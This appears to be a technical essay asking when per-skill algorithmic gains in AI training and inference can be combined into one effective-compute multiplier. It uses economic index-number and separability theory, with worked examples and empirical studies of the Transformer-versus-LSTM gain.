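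Anson Ho distinguished between scaling the new method down to match the old and scaling the old method up to match the new. The two comparisons give the same answer when the gains are equal across skills, but otherwise they agree at every level of satisfaction only if preferences meet a further condition.

Calculating a Konüs index exactly requires knowing the user's preferences in detail. Oulton (2009), in *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity*, calls this impossible in practice for official price indices, which have hundreds of components. Diewert's history estimates that a typical consumer chooses among perhaps 50,000 items. Approximating general preferences over that many items reasonably well would require about 1.25 billion parameters, and price and purchase data for about 25,000 periods. The task may be easier for AI if the list of skills is short. A quadratic formula for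 satisfaction has 10 parameters with three skills and 5,151 with a hundred.

### Where the analogy with prices holds

The budget constraint holds literally for inference compute, the compute used to run a trained system. Operations used for a coding request are not available for a translation, just as money spent on bread is not available for fuel. The constraint does not hold in the same way for training compute, because one training run serves all skills at once and nobody divides it between coding and translation.

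In this section, a gain therefore means a fall in the compute needed to perform a task, which can differ from a gain in training. If better data lets a developer train a model of the same size on less text, training takes less compute, but each coding task takes as much as before. We can therefore infer little about a software firm's inference costs from a 32× training gain in coding.

The examples also assume that ten tasks take ten times as much compute as one. Suppose instead that a system must first read a firm's existing code, which takes 20 units of compute, and that each coding task then takes 10 units. Eight tasks take 100 units in total. If each task comes to need only a quarter as much compute but the reading still takes 20 units, eight tasks take 40 units, a gain of 2.5×. The gain would be 4× only if the compute needed for reading also fell fourfold.

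More generally, the equal-gains result requires the total cost of every possible list of tasks to fall by the same factor. If costs are proportional to the number of tasks, we can check this with one measurement for each skill. If they aren't, we need to know how cost changes with the number and combination of tasks. Ragnar Frisch extended the limits on true price indices to budgets that aren't proportional in a 1936 survey of index numbers, published in the same issue of *Econometrica* (volume 4, issue 1) as Leontief's paper.

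The result still holds when the user's time is limited. Someone who must check every piece of code by hand may be unable to use four times as much of it, but they would have the same difficulty with four times the compute budget. The result equates tasks that need less compute with a larger compute budget, with everything else unchanged.

Money prices may not fall in proportion to compute, because most users pay a provider, which may not pass on its savings equally across tasks. If the compute for every task falls fourfold but the provider cuts the price of translation fourfold and that of coding only twofold, the user's gains are unequal. A provider may also cut all its prices by the same factor even though its own savings differ between tasks. The theorem would then apply to the user's spending but not to the provider's use of compute.

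If the old method couldn't do a task at any cost, the ratio of old to new cost is undefined. Price statisticians have the same problem with new products. Diewert's 2021 chapter describes one solution, which it attributes to Hicks. The missing price is replaced with a reservation price, the lowest price at which the consumer would buy none of the product. If a user would give up on a task once it cost 50 units and the new method does it for 5, we can enter a gain of 10× for that task. Another user might have given up at 20 units and would enter 4×, so the per-skill gains would depend on who is using the system.

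## Separability: how an index can exist when gains differ

Hicks's theorem holds for any user preferences, but it requires the compute for every task to fall by the same factor. Gains of 2×, 4× and 32× don't meet that requirement. A second theorem lets the gains differ and instead restricts how skills combine to produce an outcome. Diewert's 1980 chapter describes these as economists' two most general methods for justifying aggregation over goods.

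Let $E_i = g_i C$ be effective compute on skill $i$, and let $E$ be the list of these amounts for all skills. Let $z$ stand for everything else that affects the outcome, such as the number of people who work with the system. The outcome $Y(E, z)$ might be a firm's output or the number of research problems a laboratory solves in a year. One number can replace the list $E$ if

$$Y(E, z) = F(h(E), z),$$

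where $h$ is a rule that turns the list into a number. Economists then say that the skills are weakly separable from $z$. Anyone who knows $h(E)$ and $z$ can work out $Y$, so $h$ is a sufficient index for this outcome however unequal the gains are.

Suppose skill 1 is coding and skill 2 is translation, each starts with one unit of effective compute, and $h = E_1 + E_2$. Gains of 4× in coding and 2× in translation raise $h$ from 2 to 6. If $Y = z + h$, the outcome rises from 3 to 7 (2.3×) when $z = 1$ and from 11 to 15 (1.4×) when $z = 9$, so the proportional effect depends on $z$. The index is still 3× in both cases, because equal gains of 3× in both skills would have had the same effect on the outcome.

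Unlike the budget argument, separability also works for training compute. It concerns only how the outcome responds to skill levels, so it doesn't matter that one training run produced all the skills.

### The Leontief–Sono condition

We can test for separability without first guessing $h$. Masazo Sono and Wassily Leontief independently introduced the idea in the 1940s, according to Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*. Their condition uses the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one skill that makes up for losing a small unit of another while the outcome stays the same. It equals the ratio of the two skills' marginal effects on $Y$. The condition is that this ratio does not change with $z$:

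$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(\frac{\partial Y/\partial E_i}{\partial Y/\partial E_j}\right) = 0 \qquad \text{for every pair of skills } i, j.$$

If $z$ contains several things, such as staff and office space, the condition must hold for each of them.

It is easy to show that an index implies the condition. If $Y = F(h(E), z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial E_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial E_i}.$$

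The factor $\partial F/\partial h$ is the same for every skill and cancels from the ratio. This leaves the ratio of the derivatives of $h$, which doesn't contain $z$.

For the converse, we fix $z$ and draw a curve through all the combinations of coding and translation that give the same outcome. The slope of this curve is the marginal rate of substitution. If the slopes don't depend on $z$, changing $z$ leaves every curve in place, although it may change the outcome each curve represents. We can therefore choose any reference value $z_0$ and define $h(E) = Y(E, z_0)$. Two lists with the same $h$ lie on the same curve at $z_0$, so they lie on the same curve and give the same outcome as each other at every $z$. Therefore $Y$ depends on $E$ only through $h$.

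The argument assumes that $Y$ is smooth and that more of any skill always helps. Even then, the lecture notes *Homotheticity and Separability* point out that Leontief's theorem guarantees an index only near a given starting point, and that extending it to all possible combinations is difficult in general.

The proof suggests finding $h$ by holding $z$ fixed and recording the outcome as the skills vary. Economists can rarely run that experiment. Diewert notes that the formula for $h$ is generally unknown, and describes a method of Kenneth Arrow's that assumes a convenient formula and estimates it from prices and quantities. Prices are informative because a cost-minimising buyer chooses quantities at which the trade-off between two goods matches their relative price. Skills from one training run have no separate prices, so estimating $h$ for training gains requires data on the outcome itself.

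### A case with no fixed index

Now suppose $Y = zE_1 + E_2$, where $z$ is the number of engineers who can use the system's code. One unit of effective compute on coding raises $Y$ as much as $z$ units on translation, so the trade-off depends on $z$ and the Leontief–Sono condition fails. The table compares three improvements starting from $E = (1, 1)$.

| Gains in coding and translation | Outcome at $z = 1$ | Outcome at $z = 9$ |
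|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 2 | 10 |
| 4× and 2× | 6 (up 3×) | 38 (up 3.8×) |
| 3× and 3× | 6 (up 3×) | 30 (up 3×) |
| 2× and 5× | 7 (up 3.5×) | 23 (up 2.3×) |

With one engineer, gains of 4× and 2× raise the outcome exactly as much as equal gains of 3×, so a sufficient index would have to give both improvements the same value. With nine engineers, the unequal gains raise the outcome more, so the index would have to give the two improvements different values. An index that ignores $z$ can't do both, so no sufficient index exists. The increases of 3× and 3.8× don't prove this by themselves, since the outcome also rose by different factors when $Y = z + h$, where an index does exist.

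Even the ranking of improvements can depend on $z$. The firm with one engineer prefers gains of 2× and 5× to gains of 4× and 2×, while the firm with nine engineers has the opposite preference. Equal gains don't have this problem here, because tripling both skills triples $Y$ at any value of $z$.

Other skills can also play the part of $z$. A group of skills has its own index only if the trade-offs within the group don't depend on skills outside it. *Homotheticity and Separability* gives an example that we can write as

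$$Y = (E_1 + E_2)(E_2 + E_3).$$

More of any skill raises $Y$, but the trade-off between any two skills depends on all three. For example, the trade-off between skills 1 and 3 is $(E_2 + E_3)/(E_1 + E_2)$, which changes with $E_2$. So no two of these skills can be combined into an index that doesn't depend on the third.

### Decisions that separability makes possible

Robert Strotz used separability in 1957 to split a large decision into two stages. As Frondel and Schmidt describe it, the decision-maker first sorts goods into groups and chooses the best proportions within each group, then chooses how much of each group to have while keeping those proportions fixed. Under separability, the choice within a group can be made without information about the goods outside it. The entry on separability in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics shows that separability is equivalent to this kind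 of decentralisation.

An AI developer could use the same division of labour. If the outcome is separable, the developer can ask a research team to find the training method with the highest $h$ without telling the team how many engineers the developer's customers employ. In the example $Y = zE_1 + E_2$, the team would need that number to choose between a method with gains of 4× and 2× and one with gains of 2× and 5×.

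It would be more convenient still if every way of grouping the skills worked, so that coding and mathematics could share an index, as could mathematics and translation, or any other set. Diewert explains that results by Leontief and by W. M. Gorman make this very restrictive. The index must then depend on a sum of separate contributions, one from each skill. If doubling every skill also doubles the index, the only possible formulas are

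$$h(E) = \Big(\sum_i a_i E_i^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

and the limit of this formula as $r$ approaches zero, which is a weighted geometric average if the weights $a_i$ sum to one. These are known as constant-elasticity-of-substitution functions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one skill makes up for less of another, and $r$ fixes it at the same value for every pair. Skill in Python would then replace skill in Java no more easily than it replaced skill in translation, which seems implausible for most outcomes.

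### Turning an index into a single gain

Forecasters usually want a factor, such as a tenfold gain, and separability alone doesn't supply one. Let $E$ now be the list before an improvement, and let $gE$ be the list after it, with each $E_i$ multiplied by its own gain $g_i$. The equivalent multiplier $m$ is the equal gain in all skills that would have had the same effect:

$$h(mE) = h(gE).$$

If the gains are equal, $m$ is their common value, whatever the formula for $h$. If they differ, $m$ can depend on where we start.

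Suppose $h = E_1 + \sqrt{E_2}$, with gains of 2× on skill 1 and 4× on skill 2. Starting from $E = (1, 1)$, the improvement raises $h$ to $2 + \sqrt{4} = 4$. Multiplying both skills by $m$ gives the same $h$ when $m + \sqrt{m} = 4$, so $m$ is about 2.44. Starting from $E = (100, 100)$, the improvement raises $h$ to $200 + \sqrt{400} = 220$. The multiplier then solves $100m + 10\sqrt{m} = 220$, so $m$ is about 2.06.

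At both starting points, the per-skill gains were 2× and 4× and $h$ was a valid index. The multiplier fell because the trade-off between the skills changed. One unit of $E_1$ is worth 2 units of $E_2$ at the first starting point and 20 at the second. Skill 2 therefore matters less at larger scales, and the multiplier moves towards skill 1's gain of 2×. A forecaster who measured 2.44× on small systems and applied it to large ones would overestimate the benefit, even with perfect measurements of every skill.

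The multiplier is the same at every scale if $h$ is homothetic, meaning that its trade-offs stay the same when all skills grow by one factor. We can always rescale a well-behaved homothetic index so that doubling every skill doubles it. Then $h(mE) = m\,h(E)$, and

$$m = \frac{h(gE)}{h(E)}.$$

Multiplying $E$ by any factor $t$ multiplies the top and bottom by $t$ and leaves $m$ unchanged.

Homotheticity is also necessary if $m$ is to be independent of scale for every list of gains and losses. Suppose any two lists $x$ and $y$ have the same index value. Moving from $y$ to $x$ involves some gains and some losses, and its multiplier is 1. If multipliers don't depend on scale, the move from $ty$ to $tx$ must also have a multiplier of 1, so $tx$ and $ty$ have equal index values. The curves of equal outcome therefore keep their shape as the scale changes, which is what homotheticity means.

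Samuelson and Swamy helped develop the corresponding theory for prices in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974). In a 2021 chapter, Diewert credits this branch of index theory to them and Ronald Shephard, and traces its central result to Konüs and Byushgens in 1926. If preferences are homothetic, reaching twice the satisfaction costs twice as much at any prices. The level of satisfaction then cancels when we divide the cost at the new prices by the cost at the old ones, so rich and poor consumers with the same preferences have the same cost-of-living index.

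Anson Ho's two comparisons agree when the index is also homothetic, but they can differ when it is not. In the example with $h = E_1 + \sqrt{E_2}$ and a start at $(1, 1)$, scaling the old system up until it matches the new one gives a factor of 2.44. Scaling the new system down by a factor $m$ until it matches the old one means solving $2/m + 2/\sqrt{m} = 2$, which gives 2.62.

Both numbers are what economists call Malmquist quantity indexes. Such an index finds how much each of two lists must be scaled to reach a common reference outcome, then compares the two scaling factors. The lower number uses the new outcome as the reference, and the higher uses the old one. Diewert's 1980 chapter notes that such an index depends only on the technology and doesn't require producers to maximise profits. That is helpful for training gains, which have no separate market prices.

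Even with a homothetic index, the multiplier for the same gains can depend on the starting mix of skills. With $h = E_1 + E_2$, gains of 4× and 2× from $(1, 1)$ multiply $h$ by 3. If the same gains happen again, $h$ rises from 6 to 20, a multiplier of 3.3, because coding now makes up more of the total. Among smooth indices, only a weighted geometric average, or a rescaled version of one, gives the same multiplier for the same gains from every starting point.

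Homotheticity is a strong assumption because it implies that a user whose budget doubles will buy twice as much of everything. In his 2021 chapter, Diewert says this is contrary to the evidence, but he thinks homotheticity is probably an acceptable approximation for narrower groups of goods. By the same reasoning, a homothetic index of several programming languages is easier to defend than one that combines programming with translation and legal drafting.

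### Lessons from the aggregation of capital

Economists tried to meet similar conditions when they added up capital. A country's capital includes lathes, lorries and office buildings, but many models of economic growth represent all of these as one quantity. Robert Solow applied Leontief's condition to this problem in the 1950s. A single quantity of capital can exist only if the rate at which one kind of machine can replace another doesn't depend on the amount of labour.

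Suppose a factory has five type A machines and five type B machines. Each A machine needs one worker and makes 10 units a day. Each B machine needs four workers and makes 24 units a day, or proportionately less with fewer workers. If the factory has seven workers, five operate the A machines and two operate a B machine at half capacity. An extra A machine would let one worker move from B to A and make 10 units instead of 6, a gain of 4, while an extra B machine would add nothing. With 40 workers, an extra A machine would add 10 units and an extra B machine would add 24. The number of workers therefore determines which machine is more valuable, just as the number of engineers determined which AI improvement was better.

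Franklin Fisher studied the problem for many firms that have different machines, with workers free to move between firms. With constant returns to scale and one kind of machine per firm, his condition is that a machine in one firm must always act like a fixed number of machines in another. If one firm makes $\sqrt{K_A L_A}$ from $K_A$ machines and $L_A$ workers, and another makes $\sqrt{4K_B L_B}$, the best allocation of $L$ workers produces $\sqrt{(K_A + 4K_B)L}$ in total. Each of the second firm's machines counts as four of the first firm's, however many workers there are. If the two firms' machines differed in how easily labour could replace them, no fixed ratio would work.

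Gorman found a more general condition, which Diewert's 1980 chapter sets out. Once firm $m$ has chosen the most profitable number of workers, its profit must have the form

$$b(p, w)\,h_m(K_m) + c_m(p, w),$$

where $p$ stands for product prices, $w$ for wages and $K_m$ for the firm's list of capital goods. The function $b$ has no subscript, so one more unit of the capital index must add the same profit in every firm, whatever prices and wages happen to be. Diewert considers this a mild restriction if each firm has only one kind of fixed capital, but increasingly unrealistic as the number of kinds grows. A long list of AI skills is closer to the case with many kinds of capital.

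The argument over capital became known as the Cambridge controversy. Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, date it from the early 1950s to the late 1960s. The critics, including Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, were mostly associated with Cambridge in England, and the defenders, including Solow and Paul Samuelson, with Cambridge, Massachusetts. Baqaee and Farhi judge that the English side showed decisively that an aggregate production function with a single stock of capital doesn't always exist.

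The critics relied on examples of "re-switching", in which a production method stops being the cheapest as the interest rate rises, then becomes the cheapest again at a still higher rate. Samuelson published an example in 1966. One method of making a drink takes 7 units of labour two periods before sale. Another takes 2 units three periods before sale and 6 units one period before. Without interest, the first method is cheaper, at 7 against 8. At an interest rate of 75% per period, the second is slightly cheaper, at 21.2 against 21.4. Above 100%, the first is cheaper again. If capital were one quantity with the interest rate as its price, a higher rate should lead producers towards methods that use less of it. Here producers abandon the first method as the rate rises and return to it as the rate rises further, so we can't say which method uses more capital.

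### Why economists kept using the aggregate

Nearly all standard macroeconomic models still use an aggregate production function. Baqaee and Farhi suggest that the critics failed to offer a better alternative. A disaggregated model needed data and computing power that economists lacked, whereas Solow's model needed estimates of only one or two parameters. Baqaee and Farhi call the conditions for an exact aggregate "hopelessly restrictive", but researchers found the inexact one useful.

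An inexact index can predict well if the things it leaves out change little. In the example $Y = zE_1 + E_2$, the multiplier for gains of 4× and 2× from $(1, 1)$ is

$$m = \frac{4z + 2}{z + 1}.$$

If $z$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1, the multiplier stays between 2.95 and 3.05, so using 3 gives an error of less than 2%. If $z$ rises to 9, the same index predicts an outcome of 30 when the true outcome is 38. A forecaster with data only from firms with about one engineer per system would see an excellent fit and no sign of the later error.

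Official statistics provide some evidence that inexact grouping can be harmless. Diewert's 1980 chapter reports a study by Parkan, who calculated several price indices from Canadian data on thirteen consumer goods. He calculated each index twice, once from all the goods directly and once by first combining them into four groups. The two versions generally agreed to three significant figures. However, the theory behind this result concerns small changes between periods, and AI gains of 4× or 32× are not small.

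A good fit is also weaker evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately changed $z$. Suppose firms have always hired engineers in step with improvements in coding. An index might then predict output well because it captures the effect of hiring along with the effect of AI. It would mispredict output for a firm that bought the better system and hired nobody. Baqaee and Farhi similarly argue for deriving aggregate relationships from the behaviour of individual producers, because the aggregate relationships can change when policy does. They also argue that detailed data and cheap computing leave economists without their old excuses for treating capital as a single stock, and their own method allows as many separate inputs as necessary.

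### Different purposes need different indices

Even exact separability applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose a software firm's output is $9E_1 + E_2$ and a publisher's is $E_1 + E_2$. Each has a perfect index, but if $E_1$ rises 4× and $E_2$ rises 2× from $(1, 1)$, the software firm's output rises 3.8× and the publisher's rises 3×. One index can work for two outcomes only if the skills trade off at the same rate for both outcomes at all skill levels. This is why Cunningham and colleagues' model must separate the skills that speed up research from those that raise economic output.

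An index that is valid for calculating one outcome can also mislead people about something else. Frondel and Schmidt describe studies of manufacturing that combined capital and labour into one aggregate and assumed it was separable from energy and materials. Applied to costs, the Leontief–Sono condition guarantees only that the price of energy doesn't affect the ratio of capital to labour. The usual measures of substitution, such as the percentage change in demand for capital when wages rise by 1%, can still depend on the price of energy. Separability in this sense therefore doesn't justify ignoring energy when estimating how easily capital replaces labour, although many researchers thought it did. Frondel and Schmidt propose a stricter definition for such studies.

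### Testing for separability

Revealed-preference tests use people's choices to check for separability, without assuming a formula for their preferences. If someone buys one combination when another would have cost no more, we infer they consider the first at least as good. Separability requires these inferences to be consistent within the group of skills, whatever happens outside it.

Suppose a firm buys coding tasks and translations from an AI provider and pays $1 per unit for staff time in both months.

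| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a coding task | $2 | $1 |
| Price of a translation | $1 | $2 |
| Coding tasks bought | 4 | 2 |
| Translations bought | 2 | 4 |
| Units of staff time bought | 9 | 1 |

In month 1 the firm paid $10 for AI to do 4 coding tasks and 2 translations, although month 2's combination of tasks would have cost only $8. It therefore seems to prefer month 1's combination. In month 2 it paid $10 for that month's combination, although month 1's would have cost only $8, so it now seems to prefer month 2's. If the firm always prefers a higher index, no fixed index of coding and translation can explain both choices.

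The firm's choices are consistent once we include staff. Month 1's full set of purchases would have cost $17 in month 2, when the firm spent $11, so its month 2 choice doesn't show that it preferred what it bought that month. The simplest explanation is that coding tasks are more useful when more staff are available to use them, which violates separability.

Passing this check isn't enough to establish separability. A full test, which Hal Varian published in 1983, also requires an index value and an index price for each month that make the choice between AI tasks and staff consistent. If prices hardly changed, few choices could have contradicted each other, so passing may be only weak evidence of separability. The data may also fail only because the firm's preferences changed between the months.

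Other tests assume a formula for demand and check whether it fits significantly worse under the restrictions that separability implies. *Maintaining and Testing Separability in Demand Systems* applies this method to US consumption, with an emphasis on food, and finds support for the groupings that economists commonly use for food and meat. Separability can therefore be a reasonable working assumption for some groups of similar goods, though the test results also depend on how well the assumed formula describes demand.

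For training gains, which have no separate prices, a direct experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give two systems with different strengths to teams of different sizes and measure what each team produces. If small teams did better with one system and large teams with the other, no single index of the skills alone could summarize their effect on that output. If every team did better with the same system, separability would remain possible, but the ranking of another pair of systems might still depend on team size.

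## When better algorithms are equivalent to more compute

Because one training run serves every skill at once, the cost of several skills is the cost of the most demanding one, whereas the costs of several inference tasks add up. If a developer wants performance $s_i$ on each skill $i$, the old method needs

$$K(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \max_i f_i^{-1}(s_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the old method's curve of performance against compute.

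In the three-skill example, the new system used 100 units of compute. The old method would need 200 units to match it on translation, 400 on mathematics and 3,200 on coding. The old method therefore needs 32 times as much compute as the new system to match it on every skill, while twice as much is enough only for translation.

The answer changes if we start from an old system trained with 100 units of compute and ask how little the new method needs to match it. Translation takes 50 units, mathematics 25 and coding about 3. A single run must match the old system on all three skills, so it needs 50 units, and the new method saves only a factor of 2. The same improvement is worth 32× when the old method has to match the new one and 2× when the new method has to match the old, although the gain on each skill is constant.

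These calculations assume that the old method includes a fixed mixture of training data. A developer who added more code to that mixture might match the new system's coding ability with fewer than 3,200 units, but would then be using a different method.

### The equal-ratio condition

Let $a$ describe the state of algorithms and data, with higher values for better methods, and let $S_i(C, a)$ be performance on skill $i$ after training with compute $C$. Recoverability requires one number $h(C, a)$ that determines the level of every skill, whatever combination of compute and algorithms produced it:

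$$S_i(C, a) = F_i(h(C, a)) \qquad \text{for every skill } i.$$

Every skill must depend on the same $h$, but the functions $F_i$ can differ, so coding may rise steeply with $h$ while translation rises slowly.

To turn this into a test, we differentiate with respect to $a$ and then with respect to $C$. Both derivatives contain the factor $F_i'$, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{\partial S_i/\partial a}{\partial S_i/\partial C} = \frac{\partial h/\partial a}{\partial h/\partial C}.$$

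The right-hand side doesn't depend on the skill, so the effect of better algorithms divided by the effect of more compute must be the same for all skills. This condition compares the effects of algorithms and compute on different skills, whereas separability compared the effects of different skills on one outcome.

Conversely, suppose the ratio is the same for every skill at every combination of $C$ and $a$. The ratio determines the slopes of each skill's curves of equal performance, so all skills have the same curves. Any exchange of compute for algorithms that leaves translation unchanged therefore also leaves coding unchanged, and we can use the level of translation as $h$. As with Leontief's theorem, the argument requires smooth functions and applies near a given starting point.

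Suppose that doubling compute adds 1 point to a translation score and 10 points to a coding score. A new method that adds 2 points to translation and 20 to coding has the same effect as two doublings, or 4× the compute. A method that adds 1 point to translation and 50 to coding isn't equivalent to any amount of extra compute, because its translation gain matches one doubling (2×) and its coding gain matches five (32×).

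In terms of gains, performance is $f_i(g_i(a)\,C)$, and the ratio works out as

$$\frac{\partial S_i/\partial a}{\partial S_i/\partial C} = C\,\frac{g_i'(a)}{g_i(a)}.$$

The old method's curves have dropped out. As algorithms improve, the gains for all skills must grow at the same proportional rate. Since every gain equals 1 under the old method, the gains must stay equal.

### When skills improve together but unequally

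Progress can be perfectly predictable from one number without being equivalent to extra compute. Suppose the gain is always $G^{0.5}$ on translation and $G^{1.5}$ on coding, where $G$ measures the general state of algorithms. At fixed compute, anyone who knows $G$ can work out the level of both skills. At $G = 16$, the gains are 4× on translation and 64× on coding.

| System | Physical compute | $G$ | Effective compute, translation | Effective compute, coding |
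|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms | 100 | 16 | 400 | 6,400 |
| More compute | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

With the old method, a developer would need 400 units of compute to match the second system at translation and 6,400 to match it at coding, so no single run could match it at both. The equally weighted geometric average of these amounts is 1,600, which gives the second system the same effective compute as the third, even though the third is much better at translation and much worse at coding. A reader can recover every skill from $C$ and $G$, but not from their product alone.

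This problem could stay hidden for years if developers increased compute and improved algorithms at the same time. Suppose $G$ always rose in step with compute, so that a 16-fold increase in compute came with $G = 16$. Effective compute would then rise 64-fold on translation and 1,024-fold on coding. Because both skills would always rise together, a single number would predict each system's level in both. That number would no longer work for a system that combined the latest algorithms with an older system's amount of compute. Closely correlated test scores among leading models are therefore poor evidence that better algorithms act like extra compute.

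### Gains that change with scale

Suppose translation and coding have equal gains, but the gain rises from 4× at 100 units of compute to 8× at 1,000. The smaller system then has an effective compute of 400, and the larger has 8,000. Each figure is still enough to determine the system's level in every skill, so the equal-ratio condition holds. But because the gain is no longer a fixed multiplier, a forecaster who measured 4× on the small system and applied it to the large one would predict an effective compute of 4,000, half the true value.

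On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a scale-dependent gain changes the line's slope as well as shifting it left. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main estimates that the line shifts without changing slope. Testing that assumption would require capability estimates at fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, and the paper leaves this to future work.

When gains depend on scale, equal gains can look unequal. If the pass mark on a translation test corresponds to 100 units of compute with the new method, and the pass mark on a coding test corresponds to 1,000, researchers will record gains of 4× and 8×. They would have found equal gains by comparing the two skills at the same compute. Anson Ho's essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes an analysis of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu, in which the time for the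 required compute to halve varied by about a factor of ten depending on the chosen performance level.

Gains from better algorithms can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. The fastest had a 1.4× speedup over AdamW, the standard optimizer, in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion.

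The Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in most current language models, seems to have become more valuable with scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the original translation results to estimate how much compute it saved. A small Transformer trained with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP did at least as well as an earlier system that had used $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, about 23 times as much. A larger one trained with $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP performed about as well as a group of older models that had used $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, about 52 times as much. Two approximate matches are weak evidence for a trend, and they don't separate the effect of scale from other differences between the older systems.

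### Measuring the gain from LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly by training Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that processes text one piece at a time) at many sizes. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and the Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. Both were trained on the same web text, split into word-pieces in the same way, with 40 word-pieces per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design and adjusted it for model size.

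The measure of performance was loss, the error in predicting the next word-piece of unseen text. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so an estimated minimum of 1.9 was subtracted to give the remaining loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The formulas they fitted show why the gap grows. With compute $C$ in FLOP, the remaining losses were approximately

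$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

More generally, let the old method's remaining loss be $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's be $B\,C^{-\beta}$. To find the gain, we give the old method compute $C$, find the smaller amount with which the new method reaches the same loss, and divide:

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1 - \alpha/\beta}.$$

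If $\alpha = \beta$, the gain does not depend on $C$. Here, however, the exponent on $C$ is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

Changes made to the Transformer after 2017 behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" version by reversing four later improvements, such as a newer way of representing word order. Its loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so the improvements together gave an almost constant gain of only 1.33×. The gains the researchers had measured for each improvement separately multiply to 3.55×. Over the whole transition from LSTMs, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Forecasters who multiply separately measured gains may therefore overestimate the total, even at a single scale.

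These experiments measured only the loss on general web text, so they can't show whether coding and translation gained equally. If training affected every skill only through this loss, two systems with the same loss would have the same skills, however they were trained. The loss could then serve as $h$, and the equal-ratio condition would hold.

### Progress relative to which method?

The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method we choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word-piece. Developers train each model with more compute than the last, but the algorithm never changes. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×.

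*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates the confusion with an example. Suppose Transformers had an advantage of $N$× over LSTMs at the compute levels of 2018 and $10N$× at those of 2025. If developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and made no other algorithmic change, measurements against LSTMs would still show a further tenfold improvement by 2025, because developers would be using the same algorithm at larger scales.

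The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give the same gain at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7× gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20× gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP. If either is right, progress relative to ordinary Transformers would be more than zero, but it could still be much slower than progress relative to LSTMs.

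If the equal-ratio condition holds, we can describe a system by the compute that either an LSTM or an ordinary Transformer would need to match it. Each number determines the other, so we can recover the same skills from either, and both rank systems in the same order. But the conversion between them isn't a constant factor, so they can give very different growth rates. An annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without a reference method and, when the gain depends on scale, a level or path of compute.

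Forethought shows how much the path of compute can matter, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. If compute grows as it did historically, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400×, or a doubling about every 7 months. If compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain is 155×, or a doubling about every 13 months.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations could explain this, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. This gave a total gain of 3,360×, of which the move to Transformers contributed 352×. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total might be only about 20×.

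Another 3.7× came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most additional compute into larger models, while the 2022 Chinchilla rule increases model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for this change gives a gain of about 5.5× at $10^{15}$ FLOP, almost exactly 1× at $10^{19}$, and about 7× at $10^{23}$. A test at only $10^{19}$ FLOP would therefore have shown almost no benefit. The formula assumes that developers followed the older rule, and often nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

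Epoch AI objects to the long extrapolation for Transformers. The experiments, in their earlier version, used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, and less than $10^{17}$ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extended to $10^{23}$. Even the 29× gap may involve some extrapolation. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each word-piece, the largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, but the fitted LSTM line doesn't reach the lower of the two losses until nearly $10^{18}$. The smaller gap is also somewhat uncertain, since individual training runs give 5.9× and the fitted lines give 7.9×.

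Small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the estimated gain when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP at its measured value. The total gain in 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Changes whose gains depend on scale accounted for most of the progress in every version, so that conclusion is more secure than the estimate of the total gain.

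LSTMs may also be less well tuned than Transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. With better settings at larger sizes, LSTMs might fall behind more slowly. Similarly, a simple optimizer that had long seemed unsuitable for Transformers turned out to perform nearly as well as its rival with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues did try two-layer LSTMs, but these did worse than the single-layer version at every size.

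The experiments also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Forethought thinks the gains in later stages of training probably depend strongly on scale too, but knows of no study that gives those gains as a function of compute.

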